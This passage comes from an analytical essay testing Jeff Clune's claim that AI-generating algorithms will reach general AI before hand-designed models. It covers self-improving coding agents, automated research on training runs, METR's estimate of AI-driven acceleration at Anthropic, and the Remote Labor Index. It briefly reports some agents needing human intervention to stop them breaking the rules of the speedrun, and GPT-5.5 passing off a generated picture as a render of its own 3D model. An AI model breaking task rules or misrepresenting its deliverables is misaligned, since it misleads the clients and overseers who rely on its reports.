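| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
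| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row shows the ADAS approach. It accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement didn't need an agent that improves itself. Self-editing added the other 11. Removing the archive reduced the gains far more than removing self-editing did, and on Polyglot it eliminated them. This is good evidence for the point of Clune's radar example, and a reason for a search to keep odd intermediate results.

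The headline scores are probably somewhat inflated, because a search that picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks tends to pick one that was also lucky on those tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by running the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, where it scored 30.7% instead of 38.0%. The starting agent scored 14.2%, so the improvement is real, but about 16 points instead of 24.

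The evolved agents' gains carried over unevenly to other underlying models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% when run with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the starting agent by little more than one point when run with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues read these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot improvements seem mostly to have made up for o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

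The DGM gave its agent a more precise tool for viewing and editing files, had it try a task several times, and used a second model to choose the best attempt. These were sensible changes, similar to those made by people who design coding agents. The best agents matched or beat the open-source, hand-designed ones in the comparison but trailed the best closed systems. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

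A DGM run never changes the language model. People fixed its architecture, learning rule and weights in advance, as well as the benchmark and the rules for running the archive. Zhang and colleagues say the agents could in principle rewrite the script that trains the model, but left this for later because it would take so much computation. (Some later systems, including Hyperagents, let the agent edit the improvement procedure as well.) Meanwhile, model developers have made the benchmark obsolete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly perfect scores within two years. That is a gain of nearly 100 points from better training, compared with 30 from the DGM's search over agent code.

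### Automating the research paper

The AI Scientist, which Clune developed with researchers at Sakana AI and elsewhere, attempts a whole research project. *Nature* published the work in March 2026. The system builds an archive of research directions, writes and runs experiments, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

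Workshops have a much lower bar than the main conferences, and people chose which three papers to submit. The gain is also of a different kind, since reviewers judged a text and the work did not produce a better AI system. The result is still relevant to Clune's 2019 argument because The AI Scientist automatically produces the kind of paper that makes up Phase One of the manual path. A much better version would speed up that path as much as it would help anyone building an AI-GA.

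### Records on small training runs

Agent code is far from Clune's first two pillars, the architecture and the learning algorithm, but searches that rewrite training code are closer. In June 2026 Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, published an automated research system's results on three public tasks in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*.

| Task | Measure | Previous record | Recursive's result |
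|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Bits per byte after a small, fixed amount of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds of training to reach a set loss | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average speed of 235 GPU kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte is the training loss converted to another unit and measured on text the model hasn't seen. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, created NanoChat and set up a version of it for automated research. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, so the third task resembles AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini.

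Recursive reports that its NanoChat recipe reaches the old record's loss 1.3 times faster. On the speedrun, the gain is 2.2 seconds, or just under 3%. This gain may be smaller largely because contributors had already cut the speedrun's time from 45 minutes in 2024 to 79.7 seconds, which probably left much less to find. On the kernels, the system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware limit.

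In all three tasks, somebody else had set the goal, and a computer could measure progress in minutes or less. Recursive wants to go much further. In Amazon's announcement of a $410 million computing deal with the company, Recursive's Richard Socher calls AI that recursively improves itself the "clearest path to superintelligence". The June results are early steps toward that aim, and they don't by themselves show whether the agents had new ideas or made better use of existing ones.

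### New ideas or better tuning

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, gives a clearer answer because the company released the agents' notes and logs. For two weeks in May, it ran two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on a different track of the speedrun. The task was to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a target loss in as few steps as possible. The rules fixed the model, its architecture and the data, but agents could change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and some other settings.

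The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex reached 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990. Both agents started from Muon, the hand-designed optimizer that DeepSeek also uses.

Prime Intellect then traced where the winning methods came from. The agents were very good at testing, tuning and combining published variants of Muon, but they took the variants themselves from people. One of the most important, Contra-Muon, was a contributor's public proposal, which Claude Code found only because the team had restarted it and it checked the project's website again. When the human record improved partway through the experiment, the agents caught up by adopting the new human methods.

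The team also tested novelty in a phase where every idea had to pass a check that it wasn't already in the papers, on the leaderboard or in the agents' earlier runs. The agents produced a good range of ideas but couldn't make any of them beat the baseline.

The agents also made beginners' mistakes. When they tried an unfamiliar optimizer, they didn't always retune the learning rate first, so they may have abandoned some good methods too early. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the team had them remove unneeded components, one thorough round improved the record by about 20 steps, a third of the final margin over the human baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing, but sometimes to stop them breaking the rules or getting stuck on one method.

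A 2% gain from recombining other people's inventions is modest support for the shortcut reply. Still, the agents searched over part of the learning algorithm and beat a record that capable people were competing for. Google's Lion, the best-known optimizer from the older kind of search, came from a program that mutated code blindly, whereas these agents could read the literature. Human knowledge evidently made their search much more efficient, as Clune's fourth pillar predicts, but it also seems to have kept the search close to what people had already tried.

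Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* repeats the test on a larger scale, with 153 runs across 18 models. It scores each model by how much of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record it closes. Claude Fable 5 came first with 2,726 steps, or 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, the open Chinese model Kimi K3 closed 52.2%, and GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex in May, closed only 8.1%. The ranking is rough because the models had different amounts of time. Fable 5 took nearly nine days, and after the first day it had reached 3,010 steps, only slightly ahead of Opus 5 at 3,045.

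These percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. The best model beat the May record by a wide margin, but the human record had meanwhile fallen by almost 400 steps, over six times as much as the agents' 60. The "human" record may not be purely human, since contributors can use AI and build on the agents' published results. If the label is roughly fair, the models are improving quickly at this kind of research, and people were still finding larger improvements. Models stronger than Fable 5 have come out since, so the gap may not last.

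The earlier audit of DeepSeek's recipe found that people still design the machinery of machine learning. These experiments weaken that conclusion a little, because agents can now do much of the refining of an optimizer, as one would expect if the trend claim is true. But refinement was never the main obstacle for Clune's thesis, since developers already had automatic tools for choosing settings. The thesis needs searches that find new advances comparable to Muon, and the novelty phase was the most direct attempt at that.

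### The price of a full-size run

None of the searches above trained a leading language model inside the loop, and the obvious reason is cost. If evaluating each candidate takes a training run that costs millions of dollars, the search is unaffordable, no matter how good the program that proposes the candidates is.

The arithmetic favours Clune's answer, which was to search at small scale and test only a few designs at full size. Let a full-size run cost 1 unit, and suppose that a search tries $N$ designs at a small fraction $f$ of that cost and then tests the best $k$ at full size. The total is

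$$C = Nf + k$$

If a search tests 10,000 designs, each with one ten-thousandth of the compute of a full-size test, and then tests three at full size, it uses as much compute as four full-size tests instead of 10,000. The search depends on whether a design that wins at small scale also wins at large scale.

Muon is the best evidence that improvements found on small models can carry over to large ones. Keller Jordan, who runs the speedrun, developed Muon while working on small models, and DeepSeek later used it to train a model with about 13,000 times as many parameters as the speedrun's. Engineers at Moonshot had to adjust Muon before it worked well on larger models, but they kept its main idea.

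Other results carried over less well. Primer's wider inner layers helped small models much more than large ones. Anthropic describes a 2026 project in which Claude agents worked on a safety problem, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

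The value of Prime Intellect's search depends on whether the improvement it found also works on larger models. The agents used 10,000 runs to save 2% of the steps in each future run. If the improvement helps only the speedrun's small model, that model would have to be trained another 500,000 times to recover the computing. If it also works at larger scale, a single training run could save more than the search's processor time cost. At an assumed but plausible rental price of $2.50 an hour, the 14,000 processor hours cost $35,000, excluding the agents. A 2% saving on the $2.75 million it took to train the larger Olmo 3 would be worth $55,000, provided that each step costs the same.

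The cost objection succeeds against an AI-GA that trains every candidate in full, but not against Clune's cheaper version. That version closely resembles what human researchers have always done, which is to try ideas on small models and scale up the few that work. Its success would depend less on an outer loop in Clune's original sense than on whether a model can replace the judgement of the researchers who run those experiments.

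### Whole laboratories

Because leading developers pay for full-size training runs anyway, they can use each finished model to help design the next one. This process is a very slow outer loop in which each generation has one candidate, many small experiments run between generations, and the company's staff make the important choices.

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it is based on the number of lines and not their value.

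Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and uses standard economic models of how coding and other work contribute to research. In every economic model he tried, researchers speed up more than twofold. Some of his colleagues disagree. When Anthropic surveyed 130 research staff in March, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, and the company thinks the true increase was somewhat lower.

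Anthropic also gives each new model the same small test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These large gains came with people setting the goal and the checks, as they did for AlphaEvolve and the speedrun.

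In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether the models were improving faster, rather than how fast people were working. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

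METR's central estimate of the speed-up is about 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The speed-up may also apply only to tasks that a program or a model can grade, which are the tasks that developers find easiest to train on.

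METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it is less sure how much is due to AI. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

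A twofold speed-up for a laboratory implies a much larger one for its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Better algorithms improve only the efficiency, so if progress is to double without faster growth in compute, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour $L$ and from the compute $E$ that they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is

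$$g\propto L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

and with $E$ fixed, making $g$ 2 to 3 times larger takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra suspects that the figure today is nearer 10, since the easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, and stresses that this is very uncertain.

The square root reflects a milder form of the cost objection. Even with unlimited automated researchers, experiments still need processors, so progress speeds up by less than labour increases. METR reports finding no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement too.

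METR's assessment is the strongest evidence so far that pretrained models can help produce better models, as the shortcut reply predicted. But as METR understands it, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. Anthropic also reports that Claude is much worse than skilled people at choosing goals.

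Anthropic has tried to measure part of that judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% the following April. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its researchers. The rise over five months is more informative, and it is in the same skill that Prime Intellect's agents lacked when they dropped an optimizer before tuning its learning rate.

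## Whether the race to general AI has been decided

A model with the research judgement of Anthropic's best staff could do much of the work of designing its successor, and it would then be hard to say whether people or machines had built that successor. Clune's race claim depends on the answer. It also depends on what counts as general AI, since the race is already over under some definitions. The claim would be refuted if the manual path reached general AI first, but a lead for that path only makes the claim less likely.

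### Where the finish line is

Clune defined general AI only loosely in 2019 because people had argued for centuries about what intelligence is without agreeing. He also thought an open-ended algorithm wouldn't need a precise definition, because "we will know it when we see it".

By March 2023 he thought the term "general AI" needed a definition. A few years earlier everyone had used it to mean the same distant thing, but systems were now good enough that any forecast depended on the definition. He defined it as AI doing half of the work that people were paid for in 2023.

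Fixing the year is sensible because if AI takes over bookkeeping and the bookkeepers find new kinds of job, those jobs don't enter the total and so can't shrink AI's share. But "work" could mean hours, wages or tasks, and "doing" could mean that employers use AI or only that they could. Hospitals and courts, for example, might take many years to hand over work that a machine could already do. The definition also covers nursing, building and driving, so meeting it would take either good robots or a very large share of office work.

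In December 2022 Clune put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 30%. Three months later he kept that number but said he might now go a little higher. In the same conversation he said AI would probably meet his fifty-percent definition around 2030, which sounds like a chance above 30%. The date would be later under a stricter definition that requires AI to be better than people at everything. The forecast doesn't cover which path gets there first, but it is in some tension with the race claim, because the sooner general AI arrives, the less time AI-GAs have to overtake the language models that now lead.

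Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another standard in 2025, which compares AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated person. It leaves out physical work and the wide range of specialised skills an economy uses.

### What the Remote Labor Index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can do paid work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. Each project comes with a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's own result. The median project took 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority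 vote.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, reached 2.5%. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better working conditions probably explain part of the rise. In the mid-2026 tests, the center gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work.

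An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of paid work. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with the client or belonging to a team, and anything that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people could have done a third of all paid work in 2023 remotely, and that the index represented this third perfectly. The best rate would then correspond to

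$$0.413\times\tfrac13\approx 14\%$$

of paid work, and a perfect score to 33%, still short of Clune's half.

The rate also counts a $200 job and a $10,000 job equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these were worth only 1.2% of the $143,991 total. All the other agents also earned a smaller share of the money than of the projects. This may have been chance, since even Manus completed only about six projects, and the Center for AI Safety later found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer.

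The index can also understate AI's share of the work, because an agent gets no credit for completing nine-tenths of a project. If AI did 60% of the work on every job in the economy and people did the rest, it would meet Clune's definition, yet its automation rate could be zero.

People also have to check what the agents deliver. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude three-dimensional model of a bathroom and submitted a polished picture from an image generator as if it were a view of that model. The center tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.3%. Newer AI judges may be better, but as long as clients can't rely on them, people will still have to do part of each job.

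### Whether current models already qualify

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023 that general AI had already arrived. Their main reason was that language models can discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and attempt tasks that nobody trained them for, whereas earlier AI systems did one thing. They compared these models with the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was general even though later computers were far better.

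Their case is stronger now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. AI systems have also solved mathematics problems that had gone unsolved for generations.

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) treat generality as a matter of degree. They wrote that AI systems had "a substantial fraction" of human-level generality, but were far from able to do the varied work of freelancers on their own. The models have improved greatly since, but their abilities are still uneven. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against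 the group's grading criteria. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in mathematics and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Hong and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the choice of tests, which often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to developers training models towards the tests. Both sides of the dispute about whether general AI exists can accept these scores, so they disagree mostly about the definition.

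If breadth is enough to count as general AI, the manual path has won the race, because people chose the architecture and learning rule of every leading model whose design is public. Under Clune's 2023 definition, the race is still on, although a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months suggests it may not last much longer. The 2019 wording, "as smart as humans or smarter", allows either reading.

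A lower bar for general AI favors Clune's critics over his defenders, so the two sides should agree on the bar before judging which approach is ahead. The 2023 definition is a reasonable choice because Clune proposed it himself and people could measure it with some effort.

### A rule for assigning credit

Reaching general AI would not settle which path succeeded if the first system to get there mixed hand-made and learned parts. Clune admitted that such hybrids would be hard to assign to a path. But his three pillars set a standard for a pure AI-GA, which has to learn everything they cover.

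That suggests giving the credit to whoever found the indispensable parts of the first system that meets the agreed definition of general AI, whether people or algorithms. The parts to consider are its architecture, its learning algorithm and its training tasks. A part is not indispensable if developers could have replaced it with a routine alternative at a moderate extra cost, because it affected only the price. If people and algorithms each found indispensable parts, the two paths share the credit.

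If AI-GAs and the manual approach produced general AI together, that would not make Clune's claim true, because he claimed that AI-GAs would probably produce it first, not just contribute to it. But an AI-GA would still get the credit if people supplied only the simple starting materials that Clune allowed for.

### Four hard cases

| First general AI | Architecture | Learning algorithm | Training tasks | Credit |
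|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed model, scaled up | People | People | People | Manual path |
| Successor designed by a hand-built model | Earlier model | Earlier model | Earlier model | Both, unless the earlier model was already general |
| Searched architecture trained on human text | Algorithm | People | People | Manual path, or both if the architecture was indispensable |
| Learner from scratch in simulated worlds | Either | Either | Either | AI-GA path only if algorithms found all three |

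Suppose developers simply enlarge today's kind of model until it can do half of the work people did in 2023. A defender of Clune would appeal to the unification clause, because such a model has few indispensable parts and learns nearly everything else. But people found those parts one at a time and published papers about them, which is Phase One of the manual path. The defender would be right that nobody needed to assemble hundreds of parts. However, Clune expected AI-GAs to win partly because that assembly would be difficult, and in this case the difficulty would not have mattered.

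One could also call gradient descent an algorithm that generates AI. Every neural network would then be the product of an AI-GA, including the hand-designed ones that Clune contrasted with his approach.

A model that designs its successor is harder to classify. Suppose people build a model by hand, and that model then invents a new architecture, learning rule and set of training tasks for its successor, which turns out to be general AI. If the first model was already general, the manual path won before the successor existed. If it wasn't, then it was an algorithm that learned how to produce general AI, as Clune's definition requires. Even then, the result wouldn't be a pure AI-GA win, because the search depended on a hand-built model, and a Transformer trained on trillions of words is much more than a simple starting point.

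The definition of general AI also affects whether this case counts as a manual win or a shared one. Someone who requires only the mental abilities of a well-educated person will probably think that a model capable of original AI research already qualifies, which would make it a manual win. Under the 2023 definition, the same model could be a brilliant researcher and still do far less than half of all paid work. Its successor would then be the first general AI, and the win would be shared.

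Real development is messier because each generation of models already does some of the work on the next. One would have to identify when the models, rather than their developers, began to find indispensable parts. METR judges that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to training on its own, which suggests that this hasn't happened. If the next few models became general, people would still deserve most of the credit.

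A searched architecture trained on human text is an easier case to judge. Clune wrote in 2019 that architecture search would be useful both for building an AI-GA and for finding a network for one narrow job, so using it doesn't by itself put a project on the AI-GA path. The credit depends on how much the search contributed. If a developer could have matched the gain by buying more computing power, as with Primer, the credit stays with the hand-design path. If a search instead found a network that could keep learning for years without forgetting, and no hand-made design could do that at an affordable size, the two paths would share the credit.

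The human text doesn't settle this case. Clune could reasonably count the training tasks as learned if an algorithm worked out which lessons to draw from the text and in what order, like the generator with Internet access that he proposed, but not if developers picked the documents and their proportions.

A system that learns from scratch, without human data, can still be designed by hand. DeepMind's researchers chose AlphaGo Zero's network, its learning rule and the game it played. If a much broader system of that kind became the first general AI, it would be a win for the manual path, even though learning from scratch makes it look like the purest AI-GA. An AI-GA would also have to generate its own training environments.

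If algorithms did find all three, the AI-GA path would win outright, though people might be slow to recognise it. An intelligence from simulated worlds could be alien to us, and it would do none of the work that people were paid for in 2023 until it had learned about our world. His later definition therefore puts his original bet at a disadvantage, because a language model could meet that definition while the alien intelligence was still learning.

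### What would count as a loss

Critics complain that the AI-GA side can claim any outcome, and they are right unless a rule settles which outcomes count for which side. A defender could claim the scaled-up model by citing the unification clause, the successor by citing the definition of an AI-GA, the searched architecture by citing the first pillar, and the learner from scratch by citing the bet on simulated worlds. The manual side could also claim any outcome, since people write the first program in every chain and a critic could therefore call any AI-GA a human design.

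Under the rule, the race claim clearly fails if the first general AI is a larger version of today's hand-designed models, with or without more hand-made parts. It also fails if that AI learned entirely from its own experience but used a learning rule that people wrote. If a model meets the agreed definition before it finishes designing a more powerful successor, the claim has already failed.

Clune's claim could also turn out to be false for a reason unrelated to language models. He described a third route to general AI, the mimic path, in which neuroscientists copy the brain in as much detail as they can. If it succeeded first, both of the other paths would have lost the race. He thought this unlikely, because the mimic path reproduces biological details that an engineer could replace with something simpler.

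To win outright, the AI-GA side needs a system whose essential architecture, learning algorithm and training tasks all came from algorithms. The published recipes of late 2026 show real progress only on the tasks.
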